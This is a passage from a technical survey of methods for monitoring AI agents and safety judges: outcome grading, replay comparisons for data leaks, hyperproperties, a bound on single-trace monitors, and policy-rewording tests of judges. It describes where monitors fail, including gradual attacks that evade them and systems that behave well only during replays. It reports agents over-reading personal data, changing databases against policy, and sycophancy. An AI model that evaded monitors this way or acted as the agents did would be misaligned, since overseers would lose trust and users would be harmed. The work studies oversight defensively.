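Bouchard and Chauhan tell the outcome judge that "Extra harmless reads, checks, confirmations, or explanatory wording never break equivalence." This rule makes sense for predicting task success. Run B's second lookup did not affect the customer, so a judge that counted it as a difference would report a disagreement that did not matter.

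Now suppose that the airline forbids agents to open the bookings of anyone but the customer they are serving. In run D, the agent looks up a celebrity's booking and then does everything it did in run A. The net outcome is the same as A's, but the extra lookup is a violation. A monitor that receives only action types cannot detect it, because D's types are L, L, P, C, R, the same as if the agent had looked up the right booking twice. The outcome judge receives only the two transcripts. They show which booking the agent opened, but they don't include the airline's rules or anything else that indicates whether opening it was harmless.

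Agents sometimes retrieve personal data they don't need even without an attacker. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary tasks and counted a privacy leak whenever a tool call returned listed personal data that the task did not need. In one example, an agent that needed a single vital sign also retrieved the patient's national ID and home address. The leak rate ranged from 7 to 52 percent across agents and was slightly higher among completed tasks (8 to 54 percent). In some tasks, the proper and excessive requests used the same tool and differed only in the fields requested. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

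Whether a read is excessive also depends on whose standard applies. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a request literally requires, what the user would want, and what a company's rules permit. If a customer asks for an account balance, an agent may also fetch recent transactions. The customer might welcome this, but the company's privacy rules might forbid it. Seven models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as the literal request required, though *OverAct* does not treat every extra call as unwelcome or harmful.

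Software can determine which calls only read data, but not whether those calls are harmless. Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in BFCL's simulated services, compared the state before and after each call, and classified 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes. By this test, opening a private message and checking the weather are the same kind of action, because neither changes any data.

Deciding which writes were destructive required judgment even in these small simulated services. Two people and two language models labeled the functions separately, and all four agreed on only 38 of the 49 writes. For instance, they disagreed about whether overwriting a file's contents counts as deleting data. A designer labeling harmful reads would have to settle similar questions about privacy.

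### Policies that depend only on the result

A monitor can treat runs with the same outcome as the same if its policy depends only on the outcome. Many questions about task completion meet this condition, as do rules against changes that are still in place when the run ends. For such rules, checking the final state can work much better than reading the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a language model judge with final-state grading on 2,160 τ²-bench runs and found that they agreed on only 56.2 percent. In 11 runs, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. The judge passed at least 10 of these runs, apparently because the conversations went smoothly, and a stronger judge passed 6.

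A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. But it needed the benchmark's answer to whether a change was called for, which a deployed monitor would not have. Its definition of sameness is also very coarse. It would accept run C, where the task called for a database change and the agent made one, but to the wrong booking.

Comparing outcomes is unsuitable for rules about consent, access or the order of steps, and for damage that the agent later repairs. The outcome judge is instructed to judge a reversed change only by its end result, so an agent that deleted a database without approval and then restored it would match one that never touched it. Outcome grading can also penalize caution. In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the scripted user never answers questions, so an agent that asks permission before deleting a file and waits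 fails the turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who replied, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose by 4.4 points. But most of the model's questions sought clarification rather than permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, the model completed only 6 with permission for every such action.

One remedy is to broaden the outcome to include the data the agent has received. Run D then no longer matches run A, because the agent in run D has received a stranger's booking details. *PrivacyPeek* similarly checks what each tool call returned against a list of data outside the task's scope, but researchers had to define and review that scope for every task.

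An outcome is also known only when a run ends, too late to prevent a wrongful cancellation. Bouchard and Chauhan's method needs three more completed runs, which for a real booking would have to take place in a simulated copy of the airline's systems. They also tried a version that could work during a run by resampling only the agent's next action, without carrying it out. Its AUROC was at most 0.588 on the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini.

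## Violations that show only when two runs are compared

If an airline's agent opens a stranger's booking, it breaks a privacy rule within a single run, and a monitor with a detailed enough trace can catch it. Other violations appear only as a difference between runs. Suppose an online shop's assistant serves many customers from the same servers. Ana asks which delivery address the shop has for her, and the assistant answers "14 Elm Street". That answer is fine if the address is Ana's, but it leaks another customer's data if the address is Ben's. A monitor that reads only the conversation receives the same text in both cases.

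The shop can settle the question with a replay. It changes Ben's address to "9 Oak Road", leaves everything else as it was, and puts Ana's question to the assistant again. If the answer changes to "9 Oak Road", the assistant is using Ben's record. (A monitor that could look up Ana's record would not need the replay, but it would need access to every customer's data.)

### Rules about sets of runs

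Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary rule such as "no deletion without approval" classifies each trace as acceptable or unacceptable, and a system complies if all its traces are acceptable. A hyperproperty classifies a whole set of traces at once. An example is "the mean response time over all runs is under a second", because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

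The shop's rule is a form of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 for computers that handle secrets. Here it means that Ben's data must not affect what Ana sees. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, write such rules for AI agents as a condition on any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

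Here low(t) is the open inputs, such as Ana's request; hi(t) is the sensitive data the agent can access; and obs(t) is what the agent discloses. D keeps only the sensitive data that the agent is allowed to use for the task, and α keeps only the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy. The rule therefore contains two definitions of sameness, one for inputs and one for outputs. In the shop, D keeps Ana's record and drops Ben's, while α might keep the stated address and drop the wording around it.

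In Pandey and colleagues' example, an assistant is allowed to tell people when someone is free for a meeting, but not why that person is busy at other times. In one run, the person has an ordinary appointment and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the appointment is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11, although both slots were free in both runs. A monitor that checked the calendar would find either offer correct, so only a comparison of the two runs suggests that the reason for the appointment influenced the choice.

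Two finite traces are enough to demonstrate any violation of this rule, which makes it a 2-safety property. Violations of a k-safety property can always be demonstrated with at most k finite traces, so ordinary safety properties are 1-safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety property of a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. A monitor that receives both runs can therefore treat them as a single run of the combined system.

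Some hyperproperties require every run to have a partner run of some kind. No monitor can report a violation of such a rule, because the missing partner may still appear later. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) avoids this problem for some rules by constructing the partner, for instance by generating all the legal orders in which a run's operations could have happened.

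For the meeting rule, Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations. A system with only one possible run always satisfies the rule, because breaking it takes a difference between two runs. Every run is therefore acceptable on its own, and flagging it would be a false alarm. A monitor could still block every disclosure that follows access to private data, but it would block many harmless ones too.

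Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then received the two meeting runs one step at a time. In 30 trials each, eight never blocked a step, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked one in 3 trials, compared with 1 trial for a harmless control. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. All nine blocked an obviously improper step every time, so leniency alone does not explain why they missed the violation when they saw one step at a time. However, the 30 trials were ten scenarios repeated three times at temperature 0, so they provide little more evidence than ten trials would.

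### Sycophancy, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward whatever the user seems to believe. If a user is sure that a claim is true and the model agrees, the model may be flattering the user or may have judged the claim correctly. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, point out that the accusation is about cause and effect. It means that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken the other side. Their measure compares prompts that differ only in the direction of the user's hint:

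S = log₁₀ [P(model takes a position | hint toward it) / P(model takes it | hint against it)],

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that takes the position 60 percent of the time after a favorable hint and 30 percent after an unfavorable one scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A model that ignores hints scores zero. On moral dilemmas from the website Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13. The evidence in the two prompts has to be the same, because a model that changes its answer in response to a good argument is not being sycophantic.

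Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, places sandbagging and evaluation awareness in the same class. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, so a wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if the model would have done better without a reason to fail. Evaluation awareness becomes a problem when a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. The comparison is harder to set up in these cases because an experimenter can edit Ben's address or the user's stated opinion, but cannot directly edit what a model believes about its situation. Xu tested neither property and concedes that they remain analogies.

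### A ceiling for monitors that receive one run

Taken strictly, one conversation never proves a leak, because any answer might be an innocent mistake. But some leaks are conspicuous. If the assistant tells Ana that her delivery address is "O+", the monitor has good reason to suspect that it has read from the wrong record. Xu measures how conspicuous leaks are with the total variation distance. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ that of traces from leaking runs. Then

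TV(P₀, P₁) = the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) for any set of traces A.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no trace can come from both. It limits the balanced accuracy (BA) of every monitor that receives a single trace:

BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

The proof is short:

1. Let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. It approves a share P₀(A) of the clean runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the leaks.
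2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
3. By definition, the difference in brackets is at most TV(P₀, P₁).

A monitor reaches the bound if it approves exactly the traces that are more likely in clean runs than in leaking ones. Deciding partly at random cannot do better, because a randomized monitor is a mixture of deterministic ones.

Suppose that clean answers contain a local address 80 percent of the time and an address from elsewhere 20 percent of the time. Leaked answers contain a local address 50 percent of the time, an address from elsewhere 30 percent and a blood type 20 percent. The largest difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, for the set of local addresses, so no monitor can exceed 65 percent accuracy. The best policy approves local addresses and blocks everything else, which catches half the leaks and flags a fifth of the clean runs.

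The inequality is classical, and Xu's contribution is to measure real monitors against it. Ferrando's condition determines whether an exact monitor is possible, and this bound also limits how good an inexact one can be, however intelligent it is. Xu calls the difference between the bound and a monitor's actual score the monitor's oversight gap.

### Clean and leaking runs that look the same

To measure the gap, an experimenter has to know the total variation distance exactly. Xu therefore built 40 kinds of request, each for one field of personal data, with a pool of four interchangeable values for each field. Every test case follows the same steps:

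1. Draw two different values from the field's pool at random.
2. Toss a fair coin to decide which value belongs to the customer who is asking and which to another customer.
3. In a clean run, have the assistant state the asking customer's value. In a leaking run, have it state the other one.

Each of the four values then appears with probability 1/4 in both clean and leaking runs, so the distance is 0 and the bound is 50 percent. To make leaks easier to spot, Xu took the leaked value from a different field's pool with probability λ, which produces answers like "your delivery address is O+". No value belongs to two pools, so the distance is exactly λ and the bound is ½ + ½λ.

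Nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as monitors. At λ = 0 they all scored about 50 percent, the best possible result. At λ = 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong kind, they averaged only 60.9 percent and the best reached 70. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field's pool scored 100 percent. Stronger models did not clearly do better, but with nine models only a large effect would have shown.

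Most of the shortfall disappeared when Xu told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. This short rule raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. At λ = 0 it made no difference, as the bound requires. The original instructions were probably part of the problem. The models had to judge whether a session was "safe to release", and a blood type in place of an address can look like a harmless mix-up. They also had to reply in at most 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so they could not reason in writing.

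A control experiment shows that the bound is a fair standard only when the models have the knowledge needed to detect the leak. Xu made leaks show one designated value from the correct pool, which again gave a distance of 1. The models scored 49.8 percent because they could not work out from general knowledge of addresses which one the experimenter had chosen. However, any of these models has the knowledge to recognize that "O+" is not an address.

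Xu adopted the random draws after an earlier version of the test turned out to be flawed. In that version, a person wrote one pair of values for each of the 40 fields. Two leading language models reviewed the pairs and certified that a single conversation could not reveal a leak in any of them. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values. A fair coin would produce a split this lopsided about 3 times in 100,000.

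Repairing the flaw overturned three findings. A model that had seemed impossible to improve reached 79 percent. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but that result reversed. Models that received the customer's true value had seemed to score 90 percent without further instructions, but fell to 68.2 percent once they could no longer exploit the pattern. The random draws make reviewers unnecessary because the coin toss makes the two distributions equal.

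### Imagined and executed second runs

The central experiment tests the effects of a monitor's information and its instructions separately. Some monitors received one run, and others also received a replay with the other customer's data changed. Half were also given a rule to compare the stated values, block if they differed and approve if they matched, while the rest had no further instructions. Monitors with the rule but only one run had to predict the answer in the second run and compare it with the real answer from the first. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent.

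| What the monitor received | No rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 50.5 | 50.4 (second run imagined) |
| the run and an executed replay | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| the run and the customer's true value | 68.2 | 100.0 |

The last row covers six of the nine models. Their perfect score with the rule shows that they can compare two values reliably. Without the rule, one of them scored 49 percent even though it was given the right answer.

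Imagining a second run could not have helped, because the monitor still bases its verdict on one trace and the bound still applies, which here is 50 percent. In 62 percent of cases the models "predicted" the value they had just read, and then nearly always approved. When they invented a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15 percent of the time. Xu suggests that they gave little weight to the values they had invented.

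The correct response to a single run is that it is not enough to decide whether there was a violation, like the "?" verdict in Bollig's monitors. When Xu offered that option, the models chose it in only 12.6 percent of cases. Otherwise they guessed, and their biases differed. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the clean runs.

Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, using 40 claims and only transcripts in which the model had agreed with the user. An honest model and a sycophantic one produce the same transcript when the user is right. Seven monitors averaged 49.6 percent with one run and 50.2 percent with an imagined second one, so the same limit applied.

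The remedy worked less well here. Given a comparison rule and an actual second run in which the user took the opposite side, the monitors averaged 83.9 percent, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 100. GPT-4o mini scored 50, though it had scored in the high nineties on leaked data. GPT-4o's score fell from 99 to 89 percent when it received the rule. Success on one kind of comparison therefore seems to be weak evidence of success on another.

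A model answering a user can become less sycophantic by considering what the answer would be if the user had hinted the other way. Bhalla and Gligorić showed models ten worked examples of this reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score on debate questions with strongly worded hints fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The exercise changed the model's own answer, which a model can do by thinking, whereas a monitor needs to know what another system would have done.

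### Which differences should count

A replay is useful only if someone has decided which differences between the two answers matter. In the rule for AI agents, α specifies those differences. Pandey and colleagues initially compared the wrong thing when they checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the hidden reason for an appointment influence the slots it offered. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak that persisted across repetitions, but the raw outputs contained the same slots in both conditions. The analysis software had been counting a word that happened to differ in the phrasing. When they compared only what was relevant to the policy, they found no leak in 80 episodes.

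Xu calls the selected parts of an answer a projection, the term AgenticRV uses for the fields its monitors receive. To test how much the choice of projection matters, Xu added to the assistant's answers an incidental detail that could also come from another customer's data. A narrow monitor compared only the value the customer had asked for, while a broad one was set to block on any difference.

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested field | Leaks caught elsewhere | Clean runs flagged |
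|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow relation treats answers as the same even when they differ in the detail, which makes it too coarse. The broad relation is too fine because it separates answers that differ only in wording, so a model applying it literally would have flagged nearly every clean run. Some of the models, however, ignored harmless differences without being told to. GPT-4o flagged only 6 percent of the clean runs, but in doing so it missed 60 percent of the leaks outside the requested field.

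A theorem in the same paper shows that the prompts do not cause this conflict. Suppose an answer has m parts, called channels. A leak affects exactly one channel, which is channel j with probability pⱼ. Between two runs, channel j also varies harmlessly with probability qⱼ, independently of the others. The monitor compares the channels in a set S and blocks if any of them differs. Let P be the probability that a leak falls within S, and let β be the probability that no channel in S varies harmlessly, which is the product of 1 − qⱼ over the channels in S.

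- The monitor approves a clean run with probability β.
- It misses a leak only if the leak falls outside S and nothing in S varies harmlessly, which has probability (1 − P)β.

Balanced accuracy is the average of β and 1 − (1 − P)β, so

BA = ½ (1 + Pβ).

Adding a channel raises P but lowers β. If ten channels are equally likely to leak, P is 0.1 for one channel and 1 for all ten. The net effect of adding channels depends on how much they vary for harmless reasons.

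| Harmless variation per channel | Channels compared | Leaks caught | Clean runs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 19% | 10% | 0.545 |
| 10% | 10 | 100% | 65% | 0.674 |
| 50% | 1 | 55% | 50% | 0.525 |
| 50% | 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.5005 |

Comparing everything is better with 10 percent variation, although it flags two thirds of the clean runs. With 50 percent, it is barely better than guessing, because almost every pair of runs differs somewhere. The best number of channels to compare is about −1/ln(1 − q), which is between nine and ten for q = 0.1 and does not depend on m, the total number of channels. With 100 equally risky channels instead of ten, it would still be best to compare nine or ten, but balanced accuracy would drop to about 0.517.

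The designer can gain more by reducing harmless variation than by choosing channels. If the monitor compares each channel's meaning rather than its wording, q may fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Comparing all ten channels then gives ½ (1 + 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.95. This works only if the definition of "same meaning" still counts the leak as a difference, as the theorem assumes. The assumption that channels vary independently is also doubtful, because a model that rephrases one part of an answer will often rephrase the next.

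### How many replays it takes

If a leak always puts another customer's value into the answer, a few replays are enough to detect it. If that value is drawn at random from a pool of four, the leak goes undetected in k runs only if every run draws the same value, which has probability 4^(1−k). This is 25 percent for two runs and 1.6 percent for four. When Xu's monitors compared only the stated value, they averaged 88.4 percent balanced accuracy with two runs and 99.3 percent with four, even with free rewording between runs.

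Subtler influences are much harder to detect, because a language model's answers vary anyway. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this happens even at temperature 0. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a different total and eventually a different word. So Ana's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their data has leaked. Strict noninterference would count this as a violation, so a practical definition has to exempt it.

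A single difference between two runs then no longer proves anything. The rule becomes a statement about probabilities, namely that the distribution of answers must be the same whatever Ben's data are. Suppose that the assistant recommends express delivery to Ana in 50 percent of runs with one version of Ben's record, and in a share of 50 percent plus ε with another. Each observed share has a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the number of runs k grows. To distinguish the two, the error has to be smaller than ε, so

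k must be of the order of 1/ε².

A leak that is half as strong needs four times as many replays. With a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, it takes about 530 runs under each condition to detect a shift from 50 to 60 percent, and about 54,000 to detect a shift from 50 to 51. (That is twice the number of coins needed to tell apart two vending machines with known odds, because here the monitor has to estimate both shares.)

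Xu uses the same bound as before to prove that no test can avoid this. The k answers a monitor receives under each condition can be treated as one longer observation. The total variation distance between the observations with and without the leak is at most about ε√k, so the monitor's balanced accuracy stays near 50 percent until k approaches 1/ε². The monitor needs even more answers if they can take many different values and it does not know their usual distribution. If every answer is possible under both conditions, no finite number of runs can prove a leak with certainty.

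An operator who controls the randomness can avoid much of this burden. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audits routers, programs that decide whether a cheap model's answer is good enough or a more expensive model should try. A router must not base this decision on outputs it has not yet paid for. The audit replays each decision with the same random seed and visible information, changing one hidden item at a time, such as the expensive model's stored answer. If the router then acts differently, it must have used the hidden item. The complete audit, which also checks the event log, detected 99.8 percent of deliberately inserted faults in which a router read hidden data without logging it, and raised no false alarms on clean runs. However, all the models' answers were stored in advance, which is rarely possible with a live service.

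### Evidence from many runs

Some violations show only when more than two runs are compared. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it. The rule that the system must never output all k shares across its runs is a k-safety property, because any smaller set of shares is harmless.

Misuse of AI systems can also show only when interactions are compared. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The paper's monitor uses a language model to summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then to summarize hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user. It sends suspicious patterns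 to human reviewers. Reviewers rated 96 percent of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm. But a summary is also an observation function. It will probably record that a user clicked the same button all day, and may well omit a street name.

Xu describes related work by Stein and colleagues (2026), who argue that judges that examine one trace at a time necessarily miss failures that span several. They pool evidence from sets of 10 to 600 traces to detect distributed abuse, where the harm is spread over many runs, and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

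These methods use runs that took place anyway, while a replay deliberately changes one input. If Ben's record stays the same all year, a thousand of Ana's conversations will not show whether her answers depend on it. But a single replay would not expose a click farm. More history does not help unless the monitor connects the events in it. Xu, Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied attacks that a coding agent spreads over several changes to a program. Only giving monitors more of the history left them easy to evade, but adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the evasion rate of gradual attacks from 93 to 47 percent.

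### When a replay is possible

Xu's sessions were mostly artificial two-line exchanges. In one more realistic test, Xu exploited a real bug in software that serves language models to make the server send one customer's stored data to another. The monitors scored 51.0 percent when given one run and 92.6 percent when given a replay and the rule. In longer sessions with tool calls, five of seven models did as well as before or better, but the other two lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. The models were well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may close much of the gap at λ = 1 or need no comparison rule, but they cannot score above the 50 percent bound where clean and leaking runs look the same.

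The operator must also know whose data to change in a replay. Changing Ben's record reveals nothing if the address came from a third customer. If the agent acts on the world, the replay needs a simulated copy of its surroundings, as Bouchard and Chauhan's repeated runs do.

A system that recognizes a replay can behave well until the replay ends. Xu accepts that the method certifies only the runs it compares, not the system's disposition. Pandey and colleagues mention that generating each answer from permitted data alone would prevent leaks without the need to detect them. An assistant that never receives Ben's record cannot leak his address, whether or not anyone is testing it. This approach requires an extra execution, and the assistant can't put the other data to good use.

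## Safety judges given the same policy in different words

A replay tests an assistant by changing one input and keeping everything else fixed. The same technique can test a safety judge, a language model that checks an agent's trace against a written policy. If someone rewords the policy without changing what it forbids, the judge's verdict on a given trace should stay the same. If someone relaxes the policy, some verdicts should change from unsafe to safe, and none from safe to unsafe.

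### Testing without an answer key

This approach is called metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), as a way to test programs without a list of correct answers. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, then compares the two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication. For two inputs it is

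Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) implies Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system under test, Rᵢ relates the inputs and Rₒ relates the outputs. If f is supposed to square numbers, Rᵢ could be "x₂ = −x₁" and Rₒ "the outputs are equal". A program that gives different results for 48,613 and −48,613 has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know the square of either.

An invariance test checks that a change to the input leaves the output the same, while a directional test checks the output against an expected direction of change. A program that returns 7 for every input passes any invariance test, but it fails a directional test that doubles a positive number and expects a larger result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds in CheckList, a method for testing language software. One task was to rate how positive or negative tweets about airlines were. Replacing one place name with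 another should leave the rating unchanged, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Google's commercial service failed 20.8 percent of the place-name tests and 34.6 percent of the tests with added insults, while Microsoft's failed 7.0 and 0.8 percent.

The same edit can belong in either kind of test, depending on where it is made. In another task, two models had to decide whether pairs of questions were duplicates. If both questions ask for the population of England, changing "England" to "Turkey" in both leaves them duplicates, but changing it in only one does not. The models failed 9 to 12 percent of the tests in which Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in both questions, and 30 to 35 percent when they changed it in only one.

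### When two policies count as the same

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied both kinds of test to safety judges. They kept each agent's trace fixed and reworded the policy. The original policy has six clauses, which cover such things as helping with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorization, and taking a consequential action that the user has not verified. A language model wrote the new versions, and three annotators compared each with the original on six dimensions:

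- **Deontic force:** how strong the obligation is ("must", "should" or "may").
- **Scope:** which behaviors the policy covers.
- **Exceptions:** which ones apply, and what triggers them.
- **Burden of proof:** who has to justify an action.
- **Default rule:** which verdict to give when the evidence is uncertain.
- **Risk threshold:** how serious an action must be to count as unsafe.

A rewritten policy counts as equivalent to the original only if all three annotators find that it preserves all six dimensions. 97 percent of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed on the first attempt, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed.

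The table shows the changes, mostly with examples from a clause that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization".

| Change | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | passive voice, clauses in another order | no |
| Synonyms | "is prohibited from" for "must not" | no |
| Exception placement | the permitted case comes first | no |
| Irrelevant details | a version number and a log entry | no |
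| Strength | "should avoid" for "must not" | possibly |
| Framing | safe conduct comes before unsafe conduct | possibly |
| Strict to lenient | in doubt, lean toward "safe" instead of "unsafe" | often, toward "safe" |

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

A judge may change its verdict even if its input stays the same, so Weng and colleagues gave each judge the original prompt three times per trace and counted how many of the three possible pairs of verdicts disagreed. The average over all traces is the judge's jitter, and

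excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − jitter.

Suppose rewording the policy flips 26 of a judge's 200 verdicts, or 13 percent. If repeating an identical prompt flips 4 percent, then about 8 of the 26 flips would be due to noise and the remaining 18 or so, 9 percent of all verdicts, to the new wording.

The correction matters most for GPT-5.4 mini. Between 6 and 10 percent of its verdicts changed under each equivalent rewrite, but 6.8 percent also changed when the identical prompt was repeated.

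### Reworded and relaxed policies

The traces were 500 agent runs with human safety labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4 mini judged all 500. Three other small models judged 200 or 300 each, and one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 200. All figures in the table are percentages. The first column of figures shows each judge's jitter, the next four show excess flips under equivalent rewrites, and the last shows the share of verdicts that flipped when the policy changed from strict to lenient.

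| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception placement | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

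Weng and colleagues report 9.1 percent as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, although Gemini's figure for the syntax change is higher, at 10.4 percent. Moving an exception affected Claude and DeepSeek most. In one run, which the human labelers considered safe, an agent republished a copyrighted article about public health. DeepSeek agreed with the labelers in all three reruns and after the syntax change. But after words were replaced with synonyms or the exception was moved, it called the run unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was authorized to use the article.

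Gemini's figures also depend on how one counts malformed replies, which a program cannot read. Gemini gave a malformed reply to the reworded policy in 153 of 735 comparisons. The excess is 7.6 percent if these comparisons are left out and 26.6 percent if every malformed reply counts as a flip.

The judges responded strongly to the lenient policy, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, so they were not ignoring the policy. But the test was easy, because the judges were told to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean toward "safe" under the lenient one.

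A judge can also change its verdict in the expected direction and still be wrong. ASSEBench has two human labels for each trace, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. For the four small judges, 282 of the 398 strict-to-lenient flips fell on cases where the two labels match, which Weng and colleagues call clear. This suggests that the judges changed too many verdicts, though the comparison is loose because the human standards were not the same as the two policies.

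The paper's conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones fits small changes of meaning better than large ones. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced between −2.5 and 6.1 percent excess flips in the small judges, no more than moving an exception did. The conclusion does not hold for the strict-to-lenient change, which flipped several times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the meaning.

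A directional test can also count how many verdicts fail to change when they should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion in a grading rubric while keeping the medical conversation and the response fixed. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8 percent did for responses written by Gemma and 32.2 percent for responses written by Llama. Some of the failures may come from imperfect reversals, because Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Still, measuring only the direction of the flips would have missed most of this problem.

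Verdicts can be much more stable when most cases are easy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models increasingly detailed versions of a moderation policy, and 95 to 96 percent of their verdicts on random posts never changed. Most random posts are probably acceptable under any version.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the agent's output is presented. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that changing the styling around an unchanged reply shifted some safety judges' verdicts well beyond their measured noise, but not others'.

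Different judges tend to flip on different traces, so Weng and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. If three judges agree at first and each has an independent 5 percent chance of flipping, the majority changes only 0.7 percent of the time. However, the paper's proof assumes that at least two judges must flip to change the majority. This is false when the judges start out split two to one, because a single flip can then change the majority. In that case, the majority changes about 9 percent of the time.

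### Flips on clear cases

Inconsistency in a judge is worse on clear cases than on cases that people also find hard. Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable when it occurs on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite. Unreasonable flips made up 18 to 43 percent of the flips they observed in the small judges and 31 percent of those in GPT-5.6 Sol. They take the GPT-5.6 Sol result as evidence that even a frontier judge fails the test.

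That inference is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips. Suppose a judge flips at random, equally often on every trace and under each of the five rewrites other than the irrelevant details and the strict-to-lenient change. Three of those five are equivalent rewrites, and two thirds of the relevant traces in GPT-5.6 Sol's sample were clear cases, so 3/5 × 2/3 = 40 percent of the random judge's flips would be unreasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 percent could therefore be noise.

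On the other hand, its excess of −0.8 percent may make it look slightly too good. The reference verdict for each trace is the majority of the three reruns, which is steadier than any single run. If the flips were counted against that majority, noise alone would cause between half and all of the flips estimated from the jitter, so the real effect of rewording could be as high as 2.3 percent.

The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It was between 2.7 and 6.5 percent for the four small judges and statistically distinguishable from zero for each, so ambiguous cases can't explain the whole effect.

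An unreasonable flip can correct a judge's mistake. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called the run unsafe in all three reruns. Moving an exception in the policy changed the verdict to safe.

### One score for three tests

Weng and colleagues combine their results in a Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]).

Here E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites (or zero if that is negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips that are unreasonable. For DeepSeek,

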